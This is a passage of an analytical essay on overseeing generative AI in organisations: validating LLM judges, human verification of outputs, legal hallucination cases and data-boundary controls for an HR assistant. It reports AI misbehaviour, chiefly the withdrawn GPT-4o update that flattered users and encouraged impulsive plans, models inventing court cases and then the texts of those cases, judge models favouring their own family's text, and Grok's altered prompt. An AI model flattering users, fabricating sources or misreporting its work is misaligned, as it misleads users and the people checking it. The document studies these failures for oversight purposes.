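If an update to the judge raises its false alarm rate from 5% to 5.5%, the same formula gives an error rate of 1.6%. The bank would think its letters had become much worse when only the judge had changed. The bank therefore needs fresh human labels for the judge as well as the assistant.

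Published validations give very different results. *Who judges the judges?* (Dussert, 2026) presents a system that scores outputs against criteria such as privacy and transparency and stops using any model that falls below a minimum. Four small models served as judges. On yes-or-no questions about 49 cases that a person had labelled, they agreed with the labels 51.5% to 69.1% of the time, while a coin toss would agree about half the time. Changing the order of the questions reduced agreement by up to 25 percentage points. Some judges also gave a verdict that contradicted their own reasoning.

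Larger models can do much better. In *MonperrusBench*, Monperrus (2026) asked 29 models about his own life and had leading models check the answers for false statements. As judges, these leading models achieved an F1 score of 0.93, where 1 would mean that they flagged every known falsehood and nothing else. This is strong evidence that a good judge can check facts when the truth is on record. But his biography is an easy case because he can settle every dispute, whereas two reviewers may disagree about whether a letter explains a refusal clearly and fairly.

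Language models acting as judges can also favour text that resembles their own. Dussert cites an experiment by Xu and colleagues with 2,245 profiles in 24 occupations, in which language models preferred job applications written by a model from their own family, regardless of quality. An employer that screens applications with a language model could therefore favour candidates who used a model from the same family.

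Tempest-Walters (2026), in *Toward AI epidemiology*, accepts that using one opaque model to judge another is circular and proposes testing the judge in stages. The first stage checks whether the judge gives the same scores when it sees the same cases again, which it did across two runs in a small test. A judge with a fixed bias would also pass this check. A later stage, not yet carried out, would test whether low scores predict bad outcomes. Tempest-Walters also scores compliance with policy separately from support by evidence, and the two scores differed in 51% of the outputs tested. A single minimum score would have hidden this difference. In the paper's hypothetical example, a mortgage refusal follows the bank's lending policy but relies on a weak predictor of default.

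### Metrics that passed a flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company's standard evaluations of the update looked good and that the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off," but OpenAI gave more weight to these results and released the update. No evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

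The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks helped weaken the reward that had kept flattery in check. The trial with users relied partly on the same ratings, so one of the numbers was unreliable from the start. If people reward flattery, a model trained on their approval will do well in a test of their approval. A higher pass mark wouldn't have helped, because the flattery was raising the score.

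OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see from early use and users' feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. It has since promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the user trials look good, and to add tests for sycophancy.

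The company wrote this account itself, a week after the event, and left out the scores and the number of testers who had doubts. It also did not report how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out well, so nobody can tell how reliable such doubts are or how many good releases a company would delay by acting on all of them. The case is still good evidence that thresholds cover only the faults somebody thought to measure. The testers noticed a fault that no score measured, which is a reason to give people the power to stop a release as well as the task of reading flagged outputs.

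### Tests that would settle the question

A deployer could supply the missing evidence for single answers by testing a model on 1,000 of its own past questions. It would state thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%, publish the error and abstention rates at each, and repeat the test after the vendor's next update. If the share of wrong answers stayed below 10% at the highest threshold both times, the threshold would work for that use. The results for the four models of 2025 suggest that they would have failed this test, but Claude Fable 5.2 and the Gemini 4 models might pass.

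Capability-based monitoring needs a trial in real hospitals. Researchers could plant known omissions in a few drafts, restore the missing text before anyone relied on it, and compare how quickly separate counts for each task and pooled counts across tasks detected the problem. Some omissions should affect every task and others only one, because separate counts are weaker at detecting shared problems and pooled counts are weaker at detecting problems confined to one task.

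If employees correct every letter that a judge model gives a low score, nobody learns whether those letters would have done harm. The bank can avoid this problem by running the judge on letters it sent before it had one. Suppose that 2% of the letters with low scores had led to an appeal or a correction, compared with 1% of the others. The bank would need about 2,300 letters in each group to detect the difference reliably. At 20,000 letters a month, with 1,170 of them getting low scores, two months of archived letters would be enough.

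## Whether people catch errors by checking outside the chat

Some wrong answers pass any threshold, and the reader is then often the last person who can catch them. She can ask the model whether it is sure, or she can use outside verification, which means checking the output against a source or test that the model did not produce and that she reaches outside the chat. Chatbot makers already tell users to double-check answers. How much this advice helps depends on how many users follow it and how many errors they find.

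### Why asking the model again is weak evidence

In 2023, two New York lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the airline's lawyers challenged the citations, the two submitted copies of the decisions. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's public database, records that ChatGPT had written the copies too, and that they contained further false citations. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty, partly because the two had stood by the cases instead of correcting the record.

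A model that has invented a legal case can just as easily invent the text of that case when a user asks for it. It produces both answers from the same learned numbers, and the second also builds on the first, which is still in the conversation. The model's stated confidence doesn't help much either. Moore (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that stated confidence exceeds accuracy on average, and by more on hard tasks, where people most need a warning. Asking the question again from scratch and comparing the answers is better, but in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, a quarter of the GPT-5 answers that passed such a test were still wrong.

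A good check fails for different reasons than the model does. For example, if a model gets 4% of answers wrong and a check whose failures are unrelated to the model's misses one error in five, 0.8% of answers are wrong and go unnoticed. If the check instead draws on the same mistaken material as the model, it can miss every error, leaving the full 4% unnoticed.

A web search may not be an independent check on a chatbot's answer. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) describes people verifying answers with search engines, the same tools that chatbots use to produce them. Search engines also give their own AI answers. In November 2026 the Guardian reported that a senior Crown prosecutor had cited a precedent that did not exist. The newspaper understood that the reference came from an AI response to an internet search, and it reported that two High Court judges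 called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes the report.

A link from the model can still lead to an independent source, because the text of a judgment in a court database doesn't depend on who links to it. But the model's output determines which judgments are linked, so a reader who follows only those links may miss a later case that reached the opposite conclusion.

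### Where to check four kinds of output

Legal citations can be checked against a court database. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, explains which check catches which mistake. Free Law Project, the nonprofit that published the guide, offers a free lookup that shows whether a case exists, and a version for developers that compares every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on file. Someone still has to read the case to see whether it supports the argument. A citator, which tracks later rulings, shows whether a court has since overturned the case. If the brief concedes a point the client could have won, only a lawyer who knows the client's case is likely to notice.

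A clinician who looks up each statement of a summary in the patient's record will find the false ones. To find omissions, she has to start from the record and look for each allergy, drug and diagnosis in the summary. Both checks assume that the record is right, and if a language model wrote some of the notes in it, they are less independent than they look.

Code is the easiest of the four to check repeatedly. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones, and a developer can rerun thousands of tests after every change. But someone has to supply the expected results, and if the model wrote both the program and the tests, one misreading of the task can put the same mistake in both, so that every test passes.

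An agent's report that it has finished a task is itself generated text. If an agent reports that it has booked interviews with 12 applicants, the recruiter should open the calendar, count the interviews, and look for changes nobody requested, such as a deleted appointment. A log the agent pastes into the chat is weaker evidence than one the recruiter opens in the calendar system.

### How many errors remain

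If *N* is the number of outputs, *e* the share that are wrong, *v* the share that people check and *c* the share of errors that a check catches, the number of errors left is

*N* × *e* × (1 − *v* × *c*).

With 1,000 outputs, an error rate of 4%, checks on half the outputs and a check that catches 80% of errors, this gives

1,000 × 0.04 × (1 − 0.5 × 0.8) = 40 × 0.6 = 24.

People check 20 of the 40 wrong outputs and catch 16. The other 24 go out.

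The formula assumes that people check wrong outputs as often as right ones. If they don't, *v* should be the share of *wrong* outputs that they check, as in this table.

| Situation | Error rate | Share of wrong outputs checked | Share of errors a check catches | Errors left in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4% | 50% | 80% | 24 |
| People check everything | 4% | 100% | 80% | 8 |
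| Checks are perfect | 4% | 50% | 100% | 20 |
| Wrong outputs look suspicious | 4% | 80% | 80% | 14 |
| Wrong outputs look convincing | 4% | 20% | 80% | 34 |
| Better model, complacent users | 3% | 10% | 80% | 28 |
| Much better model, no checks | 1% | 0% | – | 10 |

From this starting point, a manager prevents more errors by getting people to check the half of the answers they don't check now than by teaching them to check perfectly. Switching to a slightly better model can let more errors through if people stop checking. With a much better model, though, an office can end up with fewer errors than a careful office that uses a poor one. The formula leaves out correct answers that people wrongly change, which the experiments show is a real problem.

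### How often people open a source

Most people say they sometimes check chatbot answers. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 US adults who used AI at least monthly. Only 39 said they never verified answers, and 14 said they always did. Looking for more information online and reviewing the chatbot's sources were among the most common methods, while few people asked the chatbot how confident it was. But these are self-reports from May 2025, and "sometimes" could mean one answer in a hundred.

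In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots and observed whether they used the references, which the instructions didn't mention. For every chatbot, the students hovered over or clicked on fewer than a quarter of the references. Engagement was highest for ChatGPT, where they clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction ratings mostly stayed above 4 out of 5. The study was very small and tested 2025 products, and hovering is a crude measure of attention.

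People check more when the question is hard and the tools are in front of them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 US graduates eight difficult medical questions with prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, and put links and a search panel in the same window. Participants who saw no confidence information clicked a link in 56% of trials and searched the web in 34%. They still accepted about half of the wrong answers and rejected nearly a fifth of the right ones. One participant who reported careful web searches and high confidence got half the questions right. In the formula, *v* was fairly high but *c* was low, because a person without medical training can open the right page and not know how to interpret it.

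Another group saw an uncertainty score for each step of the model's reasoning. They clicked links in only 32% of trials and searched in 25%, with no gain in accuracy. Villavicencio and colleagues think the display let people judge reliability without leaving the page. One of Warren and colleagues' interviewees took high confidence to mean that the system had already done the checking, so she would not need to. In their separate experiment with 5,151 people, confidence and source labels had small effects on how people rated a chatbot, and the effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. The experiment did not record whether anyone checked the answers.

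People seem more likely to read the evidence itself than to follow a link to it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes a fact-checking experiment in which two passages of evidence were one click away from each claim. In that experiment, 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim, and only three participants opened none. They had to accept or decline a verdict, so they had more reason to look than someone who wants a quick answer at work, and the other studies used different tasks. Still, showing the relevant passage takes little effort and saves readers from searching for it on a long page.

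The case for warnings is weaker. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews an experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, or advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in some conditions, but they generally didn't help people tell good advice from bad, and some participants became more confident after a poor decision. *PaperTrail* (2026) is more favorable to simple, persistent disclaimers, but likewise reports that the other two methods often take extra time. A warning that makes people distrust right and wrong answers equally will reduce errors, but it will also make the tool less useful.

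### When a source seems to support a wrong answer

Readers can't reliably judge from a model's text when to check its answer. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people to estimate, from the model's explanation, the chance that its answer was right. With ordinary explanations, people rated a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one about 59% or 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models' token probabilities were higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The models included GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, so the accuracy figures are out of date, though nothing since suggests that fluent prose has become a better sign of truth.

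Experts have more knowledge to draw on, but they are subject to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations and disregard information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, from errors of omission, where they miss a problem the system did not flag.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiment on sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an assistant's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

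The sources helped them recognise good advice. When a physician was wrong and the assistant right, she switched in 77% of cases if she thought a source supported the assistant, and in 34% if she did not. When the physician was right and the assistant wrong, the same signal misled her:

| Physician right, assistant wrong | Decisions | Kept the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source seemed to support the assistant | 25 | 23 (92%) |
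| At least one source seemed to support it | 23 | 8 (35%) |

The groups are small, so the true figure behind the 35% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 53%. The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, so the questions with convincing but misleading sources may have been harder. The assistant ran on Llama 4 Scout. A stronger model would give wrong answers less often, but physicians would not necessarily be better at rejecting the ones that remain.

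*PaperTrail* summarises an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources reduced overreliance on wrong answers. The two results are consistent if the effect depends on whether the source visibly fails to support the claim. The physicians in the dermatology study read passages the assistant had selected, which were unlikely to contradict its answer. A physician who opened the guideline herself might have found the exception two paragraphs later.

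Physicians may also do better with cues about where to look. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training assessed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberately planted serious errors in three cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three models from other families. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The traffic light reflects models' opinions and can't replace checking a source, but it can help physicians decide which cases need more of their limited time. The trial tested both cues together, so it is unclear which one helped.

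### Whether the cited sources hold up

Perplexity, an AI search engine, attaches a source to its claims. The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026) describes an audit by Haus Research of 1,826 citations behind claims about 210 technology companies. Of the citations, 34.7% led to pages that would not open or contained none of the figures cited. Citations about who runs a company had the lowest pass rate, at 44.3%. A reader who opens a broken citation learns that the claim lacks support, but most readers in the experiments didn't open many citations.

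In the second audit, Trellner Research traced 215,128 machine-made "best software" pages to three linked domains, which together had become the third-largest source of evidence behind Perplexity's product recommendations. A user who opens one of these pages to check a recommendation finds the same recommendation there. The page is independent of Perplexity's model, but its owners built it to influence such models, so the agreement doesn't show that the recommendation is sound. Outside verification requires a source with its own reason to be accurate, such as a court that publishes its own judgments.

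Even tools that retrieve real legal documents make mistakes. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rates of such tools at 17% to 33%. Those rates are for an earlier generation of tools.

Some researchers don't check the references in their papers, even though anyone can look one up in a minute and authors are supposed to have read the work they cite. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audited 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that authors had included 146,932 invented references in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals caught only a fraction of them. For these invented references, the share checked, *v*, must have been close to zero.

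### Invented cases in court

Courts offer the best field evidence because opponents have a motive to check and judges record the results. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had found 2,334 cases that cite hallucinated material by 23 November 2026. Hicks notes that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

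With a few exceptions, Charlotin's database includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It therefore misses fakes that nobody noticed and those that a lawyer withdrew before the judge mentioned them. US court records are easier to search, which helps explain why the legal technology company Vaquill counted 1,492 American cases among the 2,184 listed in October. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers and litigants prepared with AI, so the database can't be used to calculate an error rate.

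Charlotin's case counts show a more encouraging trend, with 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and he told Robert that there aren't that many cases, "all things considered". More checking before filing would also reduce the count. But AI use among young US lawyers is rising, so fewer cases probably mean fewer invented citations per brief.

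Other errors may be harder to count because the cited cases are real, so looking them up won't reveal these errors. Hicks cites tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped good arguments or relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

In the Delaware dispute *Leiske v. Kidd*, a lawyer corrected a brief without opening the cases it cited. Brinsa (2026), in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, recounts that the defendants complained of fabricated quotations in the brief. The other side's lawyer admitted that he had revised it with AI and had not verified the citations, and filed a correction the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. This happened even though he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. Brinsa reports that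 the court spared the firm and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself.

Judges now treat checking outside the chat as the minimum. A US court rule quoted by UNC Law Library requires filers to verify that their authorities "exist and are accurately cited", which covers misstated cases as well as invented ones. In England and Wales, reporters found at least 25 cases this year with undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), a barrister in a £16 million oil dispute relied on an invented ruling, and the judge cautioned lawyers against using unverified AI output.

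Penalties for lawyers' AI errors vary. AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) describes a $1,000 fine and a three-hour course. Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'* reports that a federal judge in a Massachusetts insurance case barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered him to pay up to $10,000 of his opponents' costs. Some courts also want lawyers to declare their use of AI, but a declaration doesn't show that anyone read the cited cases.

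### Reviewing a score instead of a text

Human review has a longer history with predictive systems, but predictions are often harder to check than generated text. If a model gives a borrower a 30% chance of default, a loan officer can confirm his income but can't look up whether he will default. If a language model writes that the bank refused him because of his debts, she can check that against his credit file. Generated text contains more kinds of error, but many of them contradict existing information.

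In medical imaging, the reviewer has the image to check against, but reading it takes judgement, and results differ widely. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were correct; 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced.

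Other studies found much less harm. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports 560 assessments of tissue samples, in which experts abandoned a correct judgement for a wrong AI suggestion 38 times (about 7%) and a wrong judgement for a correct suggestion 29 times. Time pressure made the errors larger but no more frequent. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) describes a trial in which the system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and pathologists lost accuracy by adopting its error in 12. Part of the difference between studies comes from how they calculate rates, since 12 is 0.2% of all observations but 10% of those where the system was wrong. The mammogram study was also designed to win the readers' trust before misleading them.

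When there is no source to check against, a reviewer can stay independent by making her own decision before she sees the tool's score. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. The tool then saves no time on the decision, so this approach makes more sense for a cancer diagnosis than for a shortlist of 2,500 applicants. Reviewers also need to stay good at the task. Kellogg and colleagues suggest that hospitals require professionals to practise important tasks regularly without AI.

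### When a check is worth the time

Suppose a check takes *k* minutes and an error that gets through costs *H* minutes of someone's time, or the equivalent in money. Checking an output pays when

*e* × *c* × *H* > *k*.

If the error rate is 4% and a five-minute check catches 80% of errors, checking is worthwhile only when *H* exceeds 5/0.032, or about 156 minutes. An invented case in a brief easily does that much harm, unlike a clumsy sentence in an internal memo. If a better model cuts the error rate to 0.4%, the break-even point rises to 26 hours, and skipping the check becomes reasonable for many uses, though hardly for those involving a drug allergy.

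Checking can also use up the time that the tool saved. Suppose a lawyer saves three hours on a brief with 30 citations. If she needs four minutes to read the relevant part of each case, she is still an hour ahead, but at six minutes each she has saved nothing. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians spent 519 seconds per case with a language model and 565 without, a difference that could be due to chance. A one-minute check would have taken longer than the 46 seconds saved. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a later trial in which physicians with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. Both trials used old models, but the second suggests that a tool can be worth using for better decisions even if it saves no time.

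It makes sense to have software run the simple checks on every citation and leave the rest to people. For example, 1,000 citations might contain 40 errors, of which 25 are invented cases and 15 are misstated ones. Looking up every citation in a database could flag all 25 invented cases, along with some real ones that the database lacks. If people then read half of the remaining citations and spot 80% of the misstatements in them, they catch 6 of the 15, leaving nine errors. If people read half of all the citations without any software checks and catch errors at the same rate, 24 remain.

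Nobody has measured well how often people check wrong outputs in their ordinary work with a current model, or what share of the errors they then catch. Most of the experiments used tasks that researchers chose and models that developers have since replaced. A law firm could measure both by planting errors in drafts, recording which cases its lawyers open and how long they take, and removing any errors they miss before the draft leaves the firm. If lawyers checked 100 planted errors, the firm would know the share they catch to within about eight percentage points. It could give half the lawyers links to the sources and the other half the relevant passage beside each claim. If most of the missed errors were in claims whose sources nobody had opened, the firm should make the sources easier to open. If the lawyers had opened the right case and still missed the error, the firm would need better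 readers or more time for its current ones.

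## Whether prompts and data can be kept within set limits

Data boundaries are the rules on which data may enter a model's input and where its output may go. They have to work before anyone reads the answer, because a manager who pastes a colleague's medical record into another company's chatbot can't take it back. A false citation is easier to correct, since a lawyer who finds it can delete it before the brief goes out. Some boundaries are software that blocks an action, and others are written rules in a staff handbook.

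The employer's old scoring model took its data from a form with fixed fields, so software could reject a letter typed into a number field, and an auditor could list every kind of data the model would receive. Fixed fields don't make a model fair, since a postcode can stand in for ethnicity, but the auditor at least knows that the postcode is there. A chat box, by contrast, accepts anything, and Rai points out that a single prompt can raise problems of confidentiality, copyright, privacy, bias and accuracy at once, usually without anyone noticing.

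Suppose an employer with 2,000 staff gives its managers an HR assistant that can search staff files, draft letters and book meetings. A manager wants help with an often-absent employee and pastes in an email in which the employee mentions a diagnosis. The assistant adds absence dates from the files and a note it saved from an earlier chat. All this goes to the model's provider, which may store it. The assistant then drafts a letter and puts a meeting in two calendars.

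| Data flow | Possible failure | Controls enforced by software | Controls that rely on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| The manager pastes text | A diagnosis goes to the provider for no good reason | Website blocks, scanning, automatic redaction | Rules on approved tools and barred data |
| Retrieval and memory add text | The manager learns what is in a file she may not open | Permission checks on every file, expiry dates for saved notes | Keeping the permissions up to date |
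| The provider stores the prompt | Copies outlast the need for them | Automatic deletion, encryption | Contract terms and audits |
| Outputs and tools send data out | A letter reaches the wrong person | Restricted tools, a list of permitted network addresses | Approval of each letter |

An instruction in the system prompt, such as "never mention a diagnosis", belongs in neither column of controls, because it relies on the model.

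### What staff paste in

Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, including 32,352 with jobs, between November 2024 and January 2025 for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*. The team works at the University of Melbourne, and the accounting firm KPMG paid for part of the research. Of the employees who used AI at work, 48% had uploaded company information, such as sales or customer data, to a public AI tool, and 34% had done so at least sometimes rather than rarely. In the same group, 57% had hidden their use of AI or presented its output as their own. Two-thirds had relied on AI output without evaluating it, including 42% of the whole group who had done so at least sometimes.

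The answers are self-reported, and Gillespie and colleagues think they may understate the problem because even anonymous respondents dislike admitting to misconduct. Each country contributed about 1,000 people regardless of its population, so the averages don't represent the world's workforce. The data are also nearly two years old.

The survey's percentages cover only employees who use AI, so they leave out everyone who obeys a ban by not using it and can't show whether bans reduce misuse overall. Even so, the survey is often used to argue against bans. Misuse was most common, at 67%, among employees who said their organisation had banned generative AI, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Gillespie and colleagues suggest that outright bans may be ineffective, and Rai argues that they push staff towards tools the company cannot see. But a ban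 could raise the percentage and still reduce the number of people who upload company data. If 20 of 100 employees still used AI under a ban and 67% of them uploaded data, that would be about 13 people. If 60 of 100 used AI at a firm with no policy and 33% of them uploaded data, it would be about 20. Firms that hold sensitive data or have already had a leak may also be more likely to impose a ban.

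Approved tools don't solve the problem alone either. Gartner (2026) found that 88% of employees with access to their company's AI also used personal AI tools for work, often to save time. According to Dynamic Business, the survey covered 12,004 employees and managers in 40 countries in the first quarter of 2026. Using a personal tool doesn't necessarily involve restricted data, and Gartner sells advice on such matters. Still, employers can't assume that staff will give up their own chatbots when the company licenses another.

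There is no sign of a 2026 edition of the Melbourne survey. The closest successor is the National Cybersecurity Alliance's *Oh Behave! The 2026 Cybersecurity Attitudes And Behaviors Report* (2026), which surveyed 5,000 adults in the United States, Britain, India, Brazil and Singapore. Of those who used AI at work, 32% had shared sensitive company information with an AI tool without their employer's knowledge, and 43% said their employer had not clearly explained what they could share. Earlier reports in the series gave higher figures for such sharing, with 38% in CybSafe's *Almost 40% of workers share sensitive information with AI tools* (2024) and 43% in CybSafe's *Oh, Behave! The Annual Cybersecurity Attitudes and Behaviors Report 2025-26* (2025). The drop since 2025 may partly reflect a change in the countries surveyed, because the 2025 survey included Germany, Australia and Mexico but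 not Singapore. CybSafe, which produces the series with the Alliance, sells software for managing this kind of risk.

An employer that approves a tool normally signs a contract that sets how long the provider keeps prompts, whether it may train models on them and who may read them. The employer's handbook also bars certain data even from the approved tool. *More Opportunity, Less Risk* (2025), from FS-ISAC, a body through which financial firms share information about cyber threats, advises firms to teach staff that a generative system might not flag sensitive data and that classified information must never go into a consumer chatbot. All these measures depend on staff remembering the rules when they are in a hurry.

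Data loss prevention software depends less on an employee's memory, because it scans text leaving a company computer and blocks or flags whatever matches a rule. It works best on data with a fixed format, such as bank account numbers, and less well on a sentence about someone's divorce. It covers only the channels where the company has installed it. If 30% of restricted material goes to chatbots on personal phones and the scanner catches 90% of the rest, it stops 63% of the total. A scanner that caught 99% would stop 69%. If staff moved half of their phone use to the approved tool, the 90% scanner would stop about 77%. Employers therefore have a reason to make the approved tool pleasant to use.

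Redaction removes names and other identifying details before the text leaves. It is easy to overrate. Suppose the 2,000 employees are spread at random over 20 offices, 25 job titles and 10 starting years, which gives 5,000 possible combinations. The chance that nobody else shares a given employee's combination is

(1 − 1/5,000)¹⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 0.67.

About two-thirds of the staff would be identifiable from their office, job title and starting year alone. Real employees are concentrated in certain offices, jobs and starting years, so the share would be lower, but people with unusual jobs would still be identifiable. FS-ISAC warns of the same effect when a system connects pieces of data that are harmless individually.

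Scanning prompts also means reading what employees write. In a survey by Gillespie and colleagues, about two in five employees said that AI had already increased monitoring at work, and the researchers note that staff may take monitoring as a sign of distrust. An employer can limit the intrusion by warning employees first and reporting them only if they override the warning.

### What retrieval and memory add

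The assistant finds the absence dates by retrieval, in which software searches the staff files and copies relevant passages into the prompt. The simplest design gives the assistant a single account that can read everything. A manager who asks what people in another department earn may then get an answer, because the assistant can open files that she can't. An instruction to keep salaries confidential doesn't keep them out of the prompt, so whether she sees them depends on whether the model follows the instruction.

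Running each search with the manager's own permissions is safer, because files she cannot open never reach the model. FS-ISAC separates coarse controls, which check whether a user may search a collection, from fine-grained ones, which check each item of data. A coarse control would let every manager search all the staff files. A fine-grained control would give her the absence dates of her own team and withhold their medical notes. FS-ISAC says that fine-grained checks are more complex and need custom software, such as a layer that masks parts of an answer before the user sees it. Masking the answer is weaker than filtering the search, because a model can reveal a salary without printing it, for instance by saying that one colleague earns twice as much as another.

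Filtering by permission works only if the permissions are correct. A folder that someone mistakenly shared with the whole company years ago may have done no harm because nobody knew where it was, but the assistant will find it quickly. An employer should review old permissions before switching the assistant on. FS-ISAC recommends regular reviews afterwards, and withdrawing access when a team no longer needs it.

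Permissions record who may see a file, but not for what purpose. FS-ISAC cautions that approval of a dataset for one use does not extend to others. A manager may be entitled to see absence records to plan shifts, but using the same records to choose whom to dismiss could be unlawful. Software can prompt her to state a purpose and can block some combinations of data, but it can't easily verify that the stated purpose is the real one.

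An assistant's memory can cause the same problems later. If the assistant saves a note that an employee is undergoing treatment, the note may turn up months later in a letter about a promotion. It may also remain after HR deletes the original email. FS-ISAC points out that people can ask a company to erase their data, and that tracing it through free text is hard unless someone has tagged the text with the person's name. A saved note therefore needs a tag, an expiry date and the same access rules as the file it came from. An employer that can't provide these can switch memory off for staff matters with little loss of convenience.

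### What the provider and the logs keep

Once a prompt reaches the provider, the employer depends on the provider's software. The provider can delete prompts automatically after a fixed time, but the employer usually can't verify the deletion directly. The employer can complain under the contract and get some evidence from an audit, but it can fully protect data only by not sending it.

To investigate a bad letter, someone needs the prompt, the retrieved passages, the draft and the tools the assistant used. If the employer's own logs record all of this, they hold a second copy of medical notes and disputes, probably one that is easier to search than the original files. At 500 requests a day, an intruder who copies a 30-day log gets 15,000 requests, and one who copies a year's log gets more than 180,000. FS-ISAC advises companies to encrypt logs, restrict who may open them and monitor that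 access. An employer could also delete the full text after a month or two and keep a shorter record for longer, with the time, the user, the files opened and the version of the prompt. It would then be unable to reconstruct an old letter exactly, which matters if an employee brings a claim a year later. Letters that the company sends belong in the employee's file anyway.

### The system prompt as a controlled document

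A few words in the system prompt can change every answer a chatbot gives. In the early hours of 14 May 2025, someone at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, changed the prompt of Grok, the chatbot on the social network X. Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions on unrelated subjects. xAI said in a statement, reproduced in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, that the unauthorised change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

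xAI promised further checks so that no employee could change the prompt without review, and a team to watch Grok's answers around the clock. It also began publishing the prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that outsiders could comment on each change. The statement is the company's own, and VentureBeat notes that it named nobody and did not explain how the change got past review. Nor was this the first such case. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* recalls that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored certain sources.

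xAI had a review procedure, but an employee could still change the live prompt without it. The employer in the example can avoid this by having its production system accept only a version that two people have approved, with no way for either to put one live alone. FS-ISAC likewise wants only prompt engineers and administrators to be able to modify prompts. The HR assistant's prompt should have a named owner, probably in the HR department, since a change from "may" to "must" in a sentence about sick leave is a change of policy. Each version needs a number, a date and a reason, and each logged answer should carry the number of the version that produced it.

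Reading a new prompt is a poor way to predict its effects. In July 2025 Grok produced antisemitic posts, and xAI removed a directive from its prompt. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, said in NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) that language models don't "precisely understand their system prompts". The owner should therefore test each version on old requests, as the bank does after a vendor update, and include many unrelated to the change. A reviewer who tested the May prompt only with questions about South Africa would have missed its effect on questions about business software.

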